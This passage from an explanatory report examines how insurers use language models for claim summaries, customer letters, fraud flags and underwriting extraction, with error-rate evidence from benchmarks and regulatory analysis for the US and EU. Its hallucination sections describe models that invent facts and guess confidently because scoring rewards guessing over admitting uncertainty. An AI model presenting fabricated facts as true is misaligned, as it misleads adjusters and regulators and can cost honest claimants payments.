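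Health insurers use similar extraction for prior authorisation. Some told Humphreys that they used AI to extract and display information from scanned clinical documents. For individual plans, 52 insurers reported using AI to approve requests and only 9 reported using it to deny them. A request that the system doesn't approve still goes to a person, but a person who relies on the extracted information may deny the request because the system left out a symptom.

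### Letters to customers

To draft a letter, the software gives the model the insurer's decision, the facts recorded in the claims system, the relevant policy wording and instructions about tone. The model returns a draft, an employee checks and sends it, and the customer acts on it.

Allstate uses OpenAI's GPT models to write nearly all of its claims emails, and claims staff review them for accuracy, according to InvestmentNews' *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says*. The company sends about 50,000 messages a day. Allstate has not published how often an invented statement gets past review, but if it happened in one of every 1,000 messages, 50 customers would receive one every day.

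Allstate wanted to remove jargon and sound more empathetic, and its chief information officer, Zulfi Jeevanjee, told Kell that a measure of customer experience had improved. Plainer letters help people who have just had an accident, but some jargon has legal meaning. An insurer that "reserves its rights" is warning the customer that it may still refuse the claim. If the model changes this to "we're working on your claim", the friendlier letter omits the warning.

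A coverage or denial letter carries more risk than a routine update because the customer may rely on it when deciding whether to appeal. Suppose a letter gives a customer 30 days to dispute a denial when the policy allows 180. If the customer finds the letter on day 40, they may give up on a valid claim. The letter might also cite an exclusion that isn't in the policy, and few customers check the wording.

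The letter then becomes part of the claim file. Software may extract the reason for denial and store it as a code, which the insurer uses in reports to managers and regulators. A later summary may repeat the invented exclusion and cite the letter as its source. Because the letter is in the file, checking the summary against the file will not reveal the error. An insurer can limit this by marking which documents a model wrote and not using them as evidence about the loss or the policy.

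### Inconsistencies for fraud investigators

Language models can compare the contents of different documents, whereas older fraud models score set fields. Verisk, which sells data and software to insurers, describes using language models to summarise material, cross-reference sources and flag suspicious patterns for investigators.

Software from Nomad Data, another vendor, reads the whole claim file, including police reports, medical records and the demand letter, in which a claimant or their lawyer sets out the losses and asks for a sum. An investigator can ask, "Where does the demand letter diverge from the police report?", and the model lists the differences with page references. The investigator decides whether to pursue them, although an insurer could set the software to refer claims automatically.

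The page references let an investigator look up both passages in a minute, but they help less if the software also records "inconsistent account: yes" in the claims system and a fraud score counts that as a warning sign. The model might report that the couple first dated the leak to Tuesday and later to Thursday, even though they never mentioned Tuesday. An investigator who opened the pages would dismiss the point, but the score would already have risen. If the insurer later trains a new fraud model on past referrals, the couple's claim becomes an example of a suspicious claim.

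A real inconsistency is also not always the claimant's fault. In February 2026, Travelers launched a voice assistant, built with OpenAI's models, that takes calls from customers reporting car damage (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *Travelers to enhance customer experience with new Agentic AI Claim Assistant*). If an assistant like this recorded the wrong street and the driver later gave the right one in writing, a fraud model would correctly flag that the two records differ. Honest people also change details as they remember more.

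### How many flags are right

When fraud is rare, most of the people flagged for it are honest, a problem that forgery detectors share. In a hypothetical example, an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its system catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Claims | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 200 | 160 | 40 |
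| Honest | 9,800 | 490 | 9,310 |
| Total | 10,000 | 650 | 9,350 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags, or about 25%, are correct. In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *s* the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags, and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags, the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The formula shows that flagging fewer honest claims would raise the share of correct flags more than catching more fraud would. If the system caught every fraudulent claim but still flagged 5% of honest ones, 200 of 690 flags would be correct, or 29%. If it still caught 80% of fraudulent claims but flagged only 1% of honest ones, 160 of 258 would be correct, or 62%. At the original rates of 80% and 5%, a language model that invented an inconsistency in a further 1% of honest files would add 98 wrong flags and lower the correct share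 to 21%.

A 25% success rate might still be worthwhile for the insurer, because 650 claims picked at random would include about 13 frauds instead of 160. Whether it is acceptable for the other 490 people depends on what happens to them after their claims are flagged.

### What a flag does to an honest claimant

Gaffney found that most home insurers with AI fraud models used them to refer claims for further investigation, and that the models mostly supplemented human decisions. But in the health survey, 29 insurers with individual plans reported AI that automatically decides claims it classifies as non-fraudulent. Where insurers do this, a flag at least removes a claim from the faster, automated process.

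While the investigation lasts, the couple with the damaged roof have to pay for temporary repairs themselves or live with the leak. A household without savings may accept a low offer just to end the process. The model may also flag claimants from some racial groups more often than others, which discrimination audits can check.

The couple may never learn what caused the delay. Fewer than 10% of the home insurers told customers more than the law requires about what data they used and why. Many didn't answer when asked whether customers could challenge or correct their data outside the process that federal credit-reporting law requires. Of those that answered, just over 40% said customers could do so for data used in fraud detection. Even that right is of little use to the couple unless the insurer tells them about the invented inconsistency, so that they can explain that they never mentioned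 Tuesday.

If claimants give up and pay for the roof themselves, the insurer's records may show that they withdrew after a fraud referral. The insurer could easily count that as prevented fraud.

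## How often foundation models fabricate, and why

Insurers such as Aviva and Allstate have said little about how often their models invent facts like the inspection in the couple's file. Researchers have measured how often models fabricate, mostly using medical records, synthetic claims and pictures. The strongest models now get the great majority of individual facts right, but a claim file contains many facts, and one error can change a payment.

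### Why models invent facts

A language model learns from a large body of text to produce text that is likely to come next. Likely text is often true, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why this method would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the training data were correct. For example, no pattern connects people's names to their birthdays, so a model that never saw a person's birthday in training cannot distinguish it from the 364 wrong dates.

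They prove a lower bound on the share of a model's output that is wrong:

*err* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here *m* is how often the model would be wrong if it were used to tell valid statements from errors in an even mix of the two. |*V*|/|*E*| is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays, and *δ* measures miscalibration, which is usually small at this stage of training. If the model can only guess, *m* is one half, and nearly everything it generates on the subject is wrong. A related result is that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a newly trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

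A roof's age, like a person's birthday, is not determined by other facts. If the file gives the age, the model only has to copy it; otherwise, it can either guess or answer "not stated".

Training pushes models towards guessing. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. If benchmarks deducted three points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability *p* of being right would earn *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring because they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can outweigh all the others. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers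 to hedged ones, and models trained on their ratings learn to sound sure.

Some theorists argue that fabrication can't be eliminated, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. But a model that always answers "I don't know" never fabricates, so the proof is less discouraging for insurers than it may seem. An insurer needs a model that leaves a field blank when it would otherwise fabricate the answer, and the same paper cites evidence that models have some usable internal signal of their uncertainty.

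Gaps in the source material make fabrication more likely. RGA, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), gives the example of asking a model what a policy provides in a situation the policy doesn't address. The model may draft a plausible provision instead of answering that there is none. Models also fill gaps by inference. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, a model summarising calls between doctors listed a brain disorder caused by liver disease. Neither doctor had mentioned the disorder, but the patient was confused and had a history of cirrhosis. Several times, the model also recorded a drug as given when the doctor had said only that it was ready or being considered. A life underwriter might never question either kind of entry, because both fit the rest of the record.

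Conflicting documents cause a different error, in which the model picks a real value from the wrong place. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a report of investment holdings followed by several amendments, the last of which replaces all the earlier tables. A system that overlooks this replacement reports one holding as 181,170 instead of 164,865, and gets 308 of the document's 3,986 fields wrong in the same way. Insurance policies have the same structure when an endorsement replaces an earlier clause.

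Scans add another source of error. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) points out that a stronger language model cannot recover information lost when a scan is converted to text. If the conversion software drops a smudged date, the model may have no sign that the page contained one.

### What to measure

Suppose the couple's file contains 20 facts that an adjuster needs, and the summary makes 16 statements. Fifteen statements each match a different needed fact, and the other is the invented inspection. The *faithfulness rate*, the share of statements that the source supports, is 15/16, or 94%. The *omission rate*, the share of needed facts that the summary leaves out, is 5/20, or 25%. A shorter summary could improve the first rate and worsen the second.

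If an insurer wants to send only doubtful facts to a person, the language model's stated confidence must be well *calibrated*, just as a pricing score must be. Calibration varies greatly with the task. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert-level questions, the three most accurate models had calibration errors of 46–50%, according to Scale AI's figures for February 2026, as reported on Kris Yotam's wiki. Those models are now outdated, and the exam is far harder than a claim file. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) reports strong calibration for a model that extracted 14 variables, including medical complexity and litigation risk, from synthetic claims records.

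A fabrication rate means little without the *abstention rate*, the share of questions a model declines to answer. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested whether five models named software packages that don't exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest fabrication rate per package named (5.02%) but the lowest per response (2.15%), mainly because it refused 31.51% of the prompts.

### Summaries leave out more than they invent

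The hallucination rates below are still in circulation, but they are old and don't describe the models an insurer would buy today. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reported rates from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 21% for an open Qwen model, even though the models were given the source text. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, small models that summarised stroke procedures had rates of 23–25%, and they most often invented which side of the body the vessel was on.

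The most relevant studies come from medicine, because most underwriting applications so far have summarised clinical and medical documents, according to Gen Re's *AI in Life & Health Underwriting*. Doctors who check such summaries tend to find more omissions than inventions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians on summaries of their patients' charts. The comments were mostly positive, but physicians who reported inaccuracies mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucination. The raters of the 31 call summaries also described more omissions than inventions, and the omitted details included laboratory results and relevant history.

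These counts come from doctors' voluntary comments, so they probably miss errors that nobody noticed. A doctor who knows the patient may notice a missing test result more readily than a slightly wrong adjective. One of the reported hallucinations was such an adjective, with a narrowed heart valve listed as "severe" in the summary but "moderate" in the record.

A second study shows that a model can report an event correctly but invent the reason for it. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary care records, and raters found 11 errors in the AI summaries, only one of which they called a hallucination. The summary stated that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's diabetes control was worsening. In the record, the doctor raised it because the patient tolerated the lower dose. The drug and the increase matched the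 record, so checking the prescriptions would have missed the error, yet a life insurer might charge more for worsening diabetes.

This also limits what insurers can conclude from medical ratings of harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* rated individual errors as having a low potential for harm to patients on average. But a wrong reason for a past prescription may raise the price of a policy even if it doesn't affect the patient's care.

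*Reimagining Model Validation* (Chan, Wu and Seabaugh, 2026) is a rare published account of an insurer's own test. It describes how RGA checked DigitalOwl, a tool that summarises medical records for underwriters. A second language model compared each whole case with verified reference data, and a separate program measured how close each section was in meaning to the matching reference section. The second model's scores clustered near the top of the scale, and when a section scored well, the whole case nearly always did too. But the paper gives no error rate, and an average score reveals little about rare fabrications. The program would also probably rate "severe" and "moderate" narrowing of a valve as close in meaning.

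### Forty facts, each almost certainly right

Extraction is easier to score than summarising, because each field has a right answer. Suppose a model extracts 40 facts from a claim file and gets each one wrong 0.5% of the time, independently. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of files contain at least one error. For an insurer with 100,000 claims a year, that is roughly 18,000 files. To reduce the share of files with errors to 1%, the model would have to get no more than about one fact in 4,000 wrong.

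The share of files affected depends on whether errors are independent. It would be only 0.5% if the model got each file either entirely right or entirely wrong, and 20% if no file had more than one error. Real systems fall somewhere in between.

*InsClaimBench* (2026) contains 3,780 synthetic motor, property and health claims, each with about 23 rules to judge true or false, such as whether an expense falls under an exclusion. The best of six models, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 95.48% of the rules correctly but got every rule right in only 36.90% of claims. Independent errors would have produced about 35%, so assuming independence works well for this model. The weaker models' errors were more concentrated in particular claims.

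Errors were much more concentrated in *ExtractBench Pro*, which has 100 synthetic documents averaging more than 1,400 values each. If errors were independent, even a very accurate system would almost never extract a whole document correctly. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on values, a measure that penalises both missing and extra values, and extracted 59 documents perfectly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.1% and extracted 61 perfectly. Overlooking one rule can cause hundreds of errors in one document without affecting the next.

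In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) tested five older models on insurance claim documents that the researchers had written.

| Test | Best score on single items | Best share of documents or claims with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 96.3% | 61% |
| *InsClaimBench* | 95.5% | 36.9% |
| Goh and Mueller, insurance claims | 77.5% | 40% |

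The last row is the weakest evidence of the three, although it looks alarming. Its percentages are consistent with a sample of only 30 documents. Each of the four fields also combined several details, such as a property's type, age, address and value, so one wrong detail was probably enough to fail the whole field.

None of these tests counts fabrications separately from misreadings and reasoning errors. *InsClaimBench* does show how often a correct decision can hide an error. In 48% of all claims, GPT-5.6 Sol was right about whether to pay but had at least one wrong rule behind its decision. Models also struggled with changed facts, which are common in claims because new invoices and reports keep arriving. When a change should have reversed a broader judgement, such as what caused the loss, the models failed to reverse it 29–40% of the time, even when their original judgement had been right.

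People also make mistakes. Four claims experts who judged a sample of the same claims got 94% of rules right, slightly fewer than the best model, but they made the right payment decision 97% of the time, against 80% for the best model. The experts reportedly got every rule right in 92% of claims, which is hard to reconcile with 94% on single rules unless nearly all their errors fell in a few claims. The comparison favours the model more when the staff are less specialised. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) tested 22 models on eight facts from 2,416 reports of procedures on blood vessels in the brain and neck. The best model was about as accurate as junior medical students, and it was more accurate than staff with no clinical training on seven of the eight facts.

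### Pictures and repeated runs

A model can also give different answers to the same question. RGA notes that insurers get inconsistent results from language models even when the vendor hasn't released a new version. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, measures this inconsistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and 18 models answered each question six times.

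The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. The stricter consistency score is the probability that four runs drawn from the six are all correct, multiplied across the four variants. A model that is right on five of six runs scores 83% on a single try, but only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs exclude the failed run, so its consistency score on that question is 33%. The five best models averaged 86% on consistency, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%.

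Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. Reading text in pictures was among the models' weaker skills, although people found it easy, which is a concern for anyone who gives a model photographs of handwritten invoices. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions chosen because people can answer them, also found consistent weaknesses.

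The 86% is not an estimate of how often a model will misread a claim photograph, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and few insurers need 16 correct answers in a row about the same scene. But an insurer may well run a model on the same file twice, once for the adjuster and once for an auditor, and the two summaries may disagree.

### What the usual remedies leave

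With retrieval, a model doesn't have to answer from memory, which should help most with questions that the documents answer clearly. But the 2025 rates of 6–21% came from models that had already been given the source. The search also has to happen at the right time. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) describes a basic design in which a single model decides from the application and a fixed guidebook. That model has no structured way to handle missing information, so the alternative designs include explicit completeness checks and lookups in outside data.

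Citations make checking easier, but they are less reliable than the values they support. The best score in *ExtractBench Pro* for values that were both right and correctly located was 72%. The same system scored 96% on values alone. The systems tended to cite words printed on the page and to omit the evidence for anything they had calculated. A roof's age, for example, is often calculated from the date on an invoice and the date of the storm. Citations also don't help with omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no citation.

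Many insurers could add a second model to check the first. Goh and Mueller, who work for Cleanlab, a company that makes software for this purpose, found weaknesses in the obvious methods. A model that judges a whole document at once tends to overlook errors in some fields, and a model that scores every field in one pass gives each one too little attention. Their own method sends five differently worded requests and combines the scores, partly with a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight. If 39 fields score 0.99 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.97, but the harmonic mean is 0.67.

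A second model is less useful as a checker if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the 40-fact example, a checker that catches 80% of errors cuts the share of affected files from 18% to about 4%, while one that catches only 40% leaves about 11%. The evidence on shared mistakes is mixed. In *ExtractBench Pro*, 84 of the 100 documents were extracted perfectly by at least one of the three best systems, but no single system managed more than 61, so comparing their outputs would reveal many errors. Kelly and colleagues found more overlap on simple questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though the models had little trouble with the other three. Running one model again also fails to reveal mistakes that it repeats. About half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

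*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) likewise concluded that both specialised detectors and general models used as judges still struggled to identify hallucinations accurately. Newer models may be better judges, but the remaining fabrications will probably also be harder to spot.

Abstention deals most directly with the incentive to guess, but someone has to fill in the fields the model leaves empty. If it leaves 5% of fields empty, a file with 40 fields needs two lookups, and 100,000 such files need 200,000. Goh and Mueller describe teams that review the least trustworthy 1–5% of cases by hand and automate the rest. That can work if errors are rare, but on their own insurance documents, at least 60% of outputs contained an error, so reviewing 5% would have caught at most one faulty output in twelve.

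A confident tone does not show that an answer is reliable. When Anthropic's models failed a question in *Humanity's First Exam*, they expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not count hedging in correct answers, so it is unclear whether doubt was a useful warning of error, even for Anthropic's models.

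### From benchmarks to claim files

Some features of these tests exaggerate the problem for insurers. Zhang and colleagues made their documents harder until few or none of their pilot systems could extract the contents perfectly, and they acknowledge that the resulting documents do not resemble ordinary work. They also have a commercial interest, since their company sells one of the products they tested. Models should do much better on a routine motor claim with a one-page invoice.

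Other features make the tests too easy. The claims are synthetic text with consistent evidence, and *InsClaimBench* warns that real files have missing and contradictory documents, which encourage fabrication. The models received no scans or photographs. The benchmark also gives each claim one right answer, while an adjuster may have to decide between a homeowner's account and a roofer's.

The rates therefore transfer poorly, and an insurer would have to measure them on its own files. The patterns are more likely to hold: models omit facts from summaries more often than they invent them, they make more errors with pictures than with text, and their accuracy on single facts overstates their accuracy on whole files. In 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model answered a familiar version of the question and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Most home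 policies resemble one another, so a model trained on thousands of them may report the usual roof exclusion when the couple's policy contains an unusual one. A random sample of claims would include few such policies, so an insurer that wants to catch this error would have to add them deliberately.

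## Which rules apply to which system

Whether an insurer must address these errors depends on which rules cover the system that makes them. Some of the main rules for insurers in the United States, the EU and the UK apply when a system affects consumers. Colorado's apply when it uses certain kinds of data, and the EU's strictest rules apply only to listed uses. None applies because a model might invent a fact. Connecticut's AI guidance covers a summary of the couple's roof claim, for example, but Colorado's AI regulation for insurers does not, because it excludes home insurance.

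### Systems that affect consumers

In December 2023 the NAIC (2023) adopted a model bulletin that covers insurers' use of AI "to make or support actions and decisions that impact consumers". The word "support" extends the bulletin to most of the foundation models that insurers use. A summary that an adjuster reads before denying a claim supports the denial, even though the adjuster makes the decision. The bulletin also covers generated text. A draft the NAIC circulated two months earlier defined AI systems to include those that produce text, images, videos or sounds.

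The NAIC's model bulletin on insurers' use of AI has little legal force of its own. JD Supra, a legal publisher, notes that it is neither a model law nor a regulation. The bulletin restates that existing laws, such as those against unfair trade practices, apply to decisions made with AI. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *NAIC Model Bulletin on Use of AI by Insurers*, it also sets out the practices regulators expect from insurers and the information they may request in an examination. The central expectation is a written AI Systems (AIS) Program.

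An insurer without such a programme has ignored its regulator's guidance, but a commissioner would probably still have to show a breach of the underlying law to penalise it. The bulletin does not extend that law, so if a state's claims act prohibits only knowing misrepresentation, the misrepresentation must still be knowing to breach that prohibition.

The bulletin's term for harm, "adverse consumer outcome", also depends on existing law, because it covers only decisions that hurt a consumer in a way that violates the insurance standards the department enforces. A lower payment to the couple based on an invented inspection is an adverse consumer outcome only if it violates one of those standards.

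The bulletin takes effect in a state only when the state's insurance department issues it. By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had issued it, according to the NAIC (2026). Twenty of those states issued it in 2024, four in 2025 and none in the first four months of 2026. Some departments chose titles that reflect its status as guidance. Washington issued it as a "technical assistance advisory" and Hawaii as a commissioner's memorandum.

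None of the four most populous states has adopted it. The NAIC lists California, Texas and New York, along with Colorado, as having their own rules or guidance. It does not list Florida as having adopted the bulletin or as having its own rules or guidance. California's 2022 bulletin concerns allegations of racial bias in marketing, rating, underwriting and claims. Texas issued its bulletin in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

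That leaves 22 states on neither list. Insurers there must still obey the state's ordinary insurance laws, but the regulators have not used the bulletin to explain what those laws require of AI. This may matter less than it seems, because a national insurer is unlikely to run a separate AI programme for each state.

### Systems that use outside data

Colorado's Amended Regulation 10-1-1, *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements*, is binding. The Colorado Division of Insurance issued it under section 10-3-1104.9, a state statute on unfair discrimination. An insurer that breaks the regulation can face civil penalties, a cease-and-desist order or the loss of its licence.

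The original version took effect in November 2023 and covered only life insurers. The amended version, in force since 15 October 2025, adds private motor insurance and health benefit plans. Life insurers have had to keep their governance documents ready for the regulator since December 2024, and motor and health insurers since July 2026.

The regulation applies when an insurer uses external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS), which are data used to supplement or replace traditional underwriting factors or other insurance practices. Its examples include credit scores, social media habits, purchasing habits, court records and biometric data. It covers both the data and any algorithm or predictive model that uses them, in any insurance practice. A language model that reads claimants' social media posts for signs of fraud would probably be covered.

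Many other uses of foundation models would probably fall outside the regulation. Suppose a driver in Denver photographs a dent and a model prices the repair. The regulation counts data from internet-connected devices, including records of how a person drives, as ECDIS, but it excludes devices that need direct human intervention to collect and exchange data. A photograph the driver sends by hand is therefore probably outside the definition, while footage that a dashcam uploads automatically might be inside it. If the same insurer uses credit scores in pricing, it has to govern those scores and the models that use them, but its photo model could still be exempt.

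An insurer that uses no ECDIS is exempt from the governance requirements if an officer signs a statement every year confirming that it uses none.

The definition matters most in health insurance, where it excludes medical records. When ECDIS, or a model that uses it, informs a decision to deny or cut back a request for prior authorisation, a doctor or other healthcare provider acting for the insurer must be ultimately responsible for the decision. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) notes that the final version dropped this requirement for approvals. A language model that reads only the patient's medical records uses no ECDIS, so this part of the regulation does not apply even if the model invents a failed earlier treatment and the insurer denies the request.

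Life insurers have no such exclusion for medical records. But a report from an applicant's doctor is clearly a traditional underwriting source, so a tool that extracts facts from one probably falls outside the definition too.

These boundaries suit the regulation's purpose of finding and correcting racial discrimination. A credit score or a location can stand in for race, so regulators have good reason to watch outside data. But the trigger is poorly suited to fabricated facts, because it depends on where information came from and fabricated facts have no source.

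### New York's letter and the federal challenge

New York's insurance regulator issued Circular Letter No. 7 on 11 July 2024 to explain how it reads existing law for insurers that use AI or outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing. The letter is guidance, like the NAIC's bulletin, but it does not cover claims. An insurer would have to consider it when using AI to extract facts from a life insurance application, but not when using AI to summarise the later death claim. Debevoise considers the letter less flexible than Colorado's regulation in what it requires insurers to tell people after an adverse underwriting decision.

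The federal government has threatened to override state AI laws in general. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes an executive order in which President Trump told the attorney general to set up a group to contest any state AI law it found more than "minimally burdensome". He also told the Commerce Department to list problematic rules and threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states with AI laws. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

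By June 2026, six months after the order, the White House had shown no sign of suing a state or withholding money. Congress had stalled on a federal law, and key members of both parties had harshly criticized a bipartisan House draft. State legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year.

State insurance rules are better protected from federal override than most state AI laws, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act requires Congress to be explicit when it overrides state insurance law. A general AI law that never mentions insurance would probably leave Colorado's regulation in place, although Congress could write one that expressly covers insurance. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress.

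Even that sentence might change little in the states that adopted the NAIC's bulletin. A ban on state AI laws could remove the bulletin, but the claims and trade practices acts behind it apply to every tool and do not mention AI. A ban could affect Colorado more because the duties it imposes are in a rule specifically about data and algorithms.

### Uses on the EU's list

The EU's AI Act, which covers every sector, assigns duties mainly according to what a system is for. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI systems "intended to be used for risk assessment and pricing" of individuals in life and health insurance (point 5(c)). The Act places duties on providers, who develop systems, and deployers, who use them, and an insurer can be both.

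The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, and older articles still give that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. As of October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to an updated European Parliament research note, *AI Act* (2025).

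Some systems may be exempt from the duties for longer. If an insurer starts using a system before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. How long the system stays exempt then depends largely on whether replacing the language model inside it counts as a significant change, since AI companies release new models every few months.

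The most detailed guide to the list's scope is the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) notes that the guidelines do not change the law. The consultation on them closed in July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) predicted a final version by the end of the year.

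Under the draft, risk assessment means evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse, revoke or deliver cover, or on what terms. The draft excludes motor and home insurance from point 5(c). It also excludes claims management in health insurance, including systems that check whether a claim is valid or calculate the payment, although it acknowledges that the result might affect a person's enjoyment of their insurance. Its broad reading of health insurance includes accident, sickness and private long-term care cover.

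A system can be high-risk even if a listed use is only one of its uses. If an insurer gives all its staff one general assistant and intends life underwriters to assess applicants with it, the whole assistant might be high-risk, including when a colleague uses it to summarise a car claim. The insurer could argue that it runs several separate systems on the same model. The European Commission leaves that question to providers and market surveillance authorities, who have to assess each case. Similarly, a life underwriting system is not exempt because it includes a fraud detection feature, but a fraud detection tool that is a distinct system falls outside point 5(c).

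### When a summary is exempt

A tool that extracts facts from a life insurance applicant's medical report is harder to classify. It contributes to a risk assessment, but Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. The draft has no example from life insurance, and its closest is a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on public healthcare benefits. The Commission would exempt this system because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

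That reasoning would protect an insurer whose underwriters open the original report. It is less convincing for a tool whose main benefit is that underwriters no longer have to read the whole report. A related example is a system that summarises a conversation between an official and an applicant. This is safer because the official was there and can check the summary from memory, whereas an underwriter who has not read all of a 90-page report cannot check its summary that way.

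The draft also exempts a chatbot that answers an official's factual questions, such as how old an applicant is, partly because it "only provides existing and factual information". Unlike a database search, however, a language model can return an age that is nowhere in the file. The Commission requires the official to review the information, but its case for the exemption still depends partly on the assumption that the chatbot does not fabricate.

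Life insurers face a further obstacle because the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, as ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* explains. In EU data protection law, profiling is automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including their health. Many underwriting tools do something between copying "non-smoker" from a report into a field, which is probably not profiling, and rating the applicant's heart risk, which probably is.

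Whether a system is high-risk can depend as much on who runs it as on what it does. Point 5(a) of the list covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who can receive essential benefits, including healthcare. In the draft, a system that flags applications for sickness benefits as possible fraud is high-risk, because a flag can lead to delay or refusal even though a person investigates. A fraud flag can have the same effect on a private insurance customer, but a separate fraud tool for private health claims is outside the list.

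The same division could apply to prior authorisation. A private insurer's tool probably counts as claims management, but this is uncertain because the draft does not mention prior authorisation and its definition of risk assessment includes decisions to "deliver" services. A tool that makes the same decision for a public health authority would probably be high-risk.

The Actuarial Association of Europe objects to classifying systems by line of business and wants classification to depend on a system's autonomy and human oversight instead, according to *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026). It also wants the Commission to confirm that generalised linear models, mortality tables and other transparent methods are not AI systems. Actuaries have an interest in lighter duties for their own tools, but the current boundary does produce odd results. A fairly simple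 life insurance pricing model might be high-risk, while a language model used on house fire claims is not, even though it can invent the main fact in a claim.

PensionsEurope (2026), which represents pension providers, raises a narrower objection, that the draft treats some personal pensions as life or health insurance. It argues that the Commission cannot add pensions to the Act's list through guidance.

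### Everything else in the EU

The AI Act adds few duties for insurers outside its high-risk list. They have to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system, and help their own staff learn about AI. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, fall on developers such as OpenAI rather than on insurers that only use their models.

For these remaining systems, insurers have to look to insurance law, which EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) interprets. The Opinion, addressed to national supervisors, explains how they should apply three main sets of existing rules to AI: Solvency II, which governs how insurers manage their risks; the Insurance Distribution Directive, which requires sellers to treat customers fairly; and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer systems. EIOPA says that the Opinion creates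 no new requirements. The Opinion itself is not binding, but supervisors can act on breaches of the laws it interprets.

The Opinion applies to insurers and intermediaries and covers pricing, underwriting, claims and fraud detection, so it includes the motor estimates and claim summaries that the AI Act's list leaves out. It also specifically mentions systems that process images, video or text. How much insurers and intermediaries should do depends on a system's likely effect. Supervisors should expect less when an insurer uses a tool only internally and not for decisions that directly affect customers.

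Claim summaries are hard to place on that scale. An adjuster who reads in one that an inspection found worn shingles may pay the couple less, but because no customer sees the summary, an insurer could call it internal and do little to oversee it. An insurer that follows the Opinion properly would have to consider how adjusters use the summary as well as who can see it.

The delay to the AI Act has also left a temporary gap in the guidance. EIOPA excluded high-risk systems from the Opinion to avoid overlap with the Act, but the Act's duties for those systems do not start until December 2027. Until then, neither the Opinion nor the high-risk rules apply to a life underwriting system. Solvency II and the other insurance laws still do, as EIOPA acknowledges, but supervisors have less guidance on how to apply them.

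In its response to a draft of the Opinion, the insurers' trade association, Insurance Europe, warned that one authority might supervise an insurer's high-risk systems while another supervises the rest. Reclassifying an extraction tool near the high-risk boundary could then move it from one supervisor to the other.

### The UK's general rules

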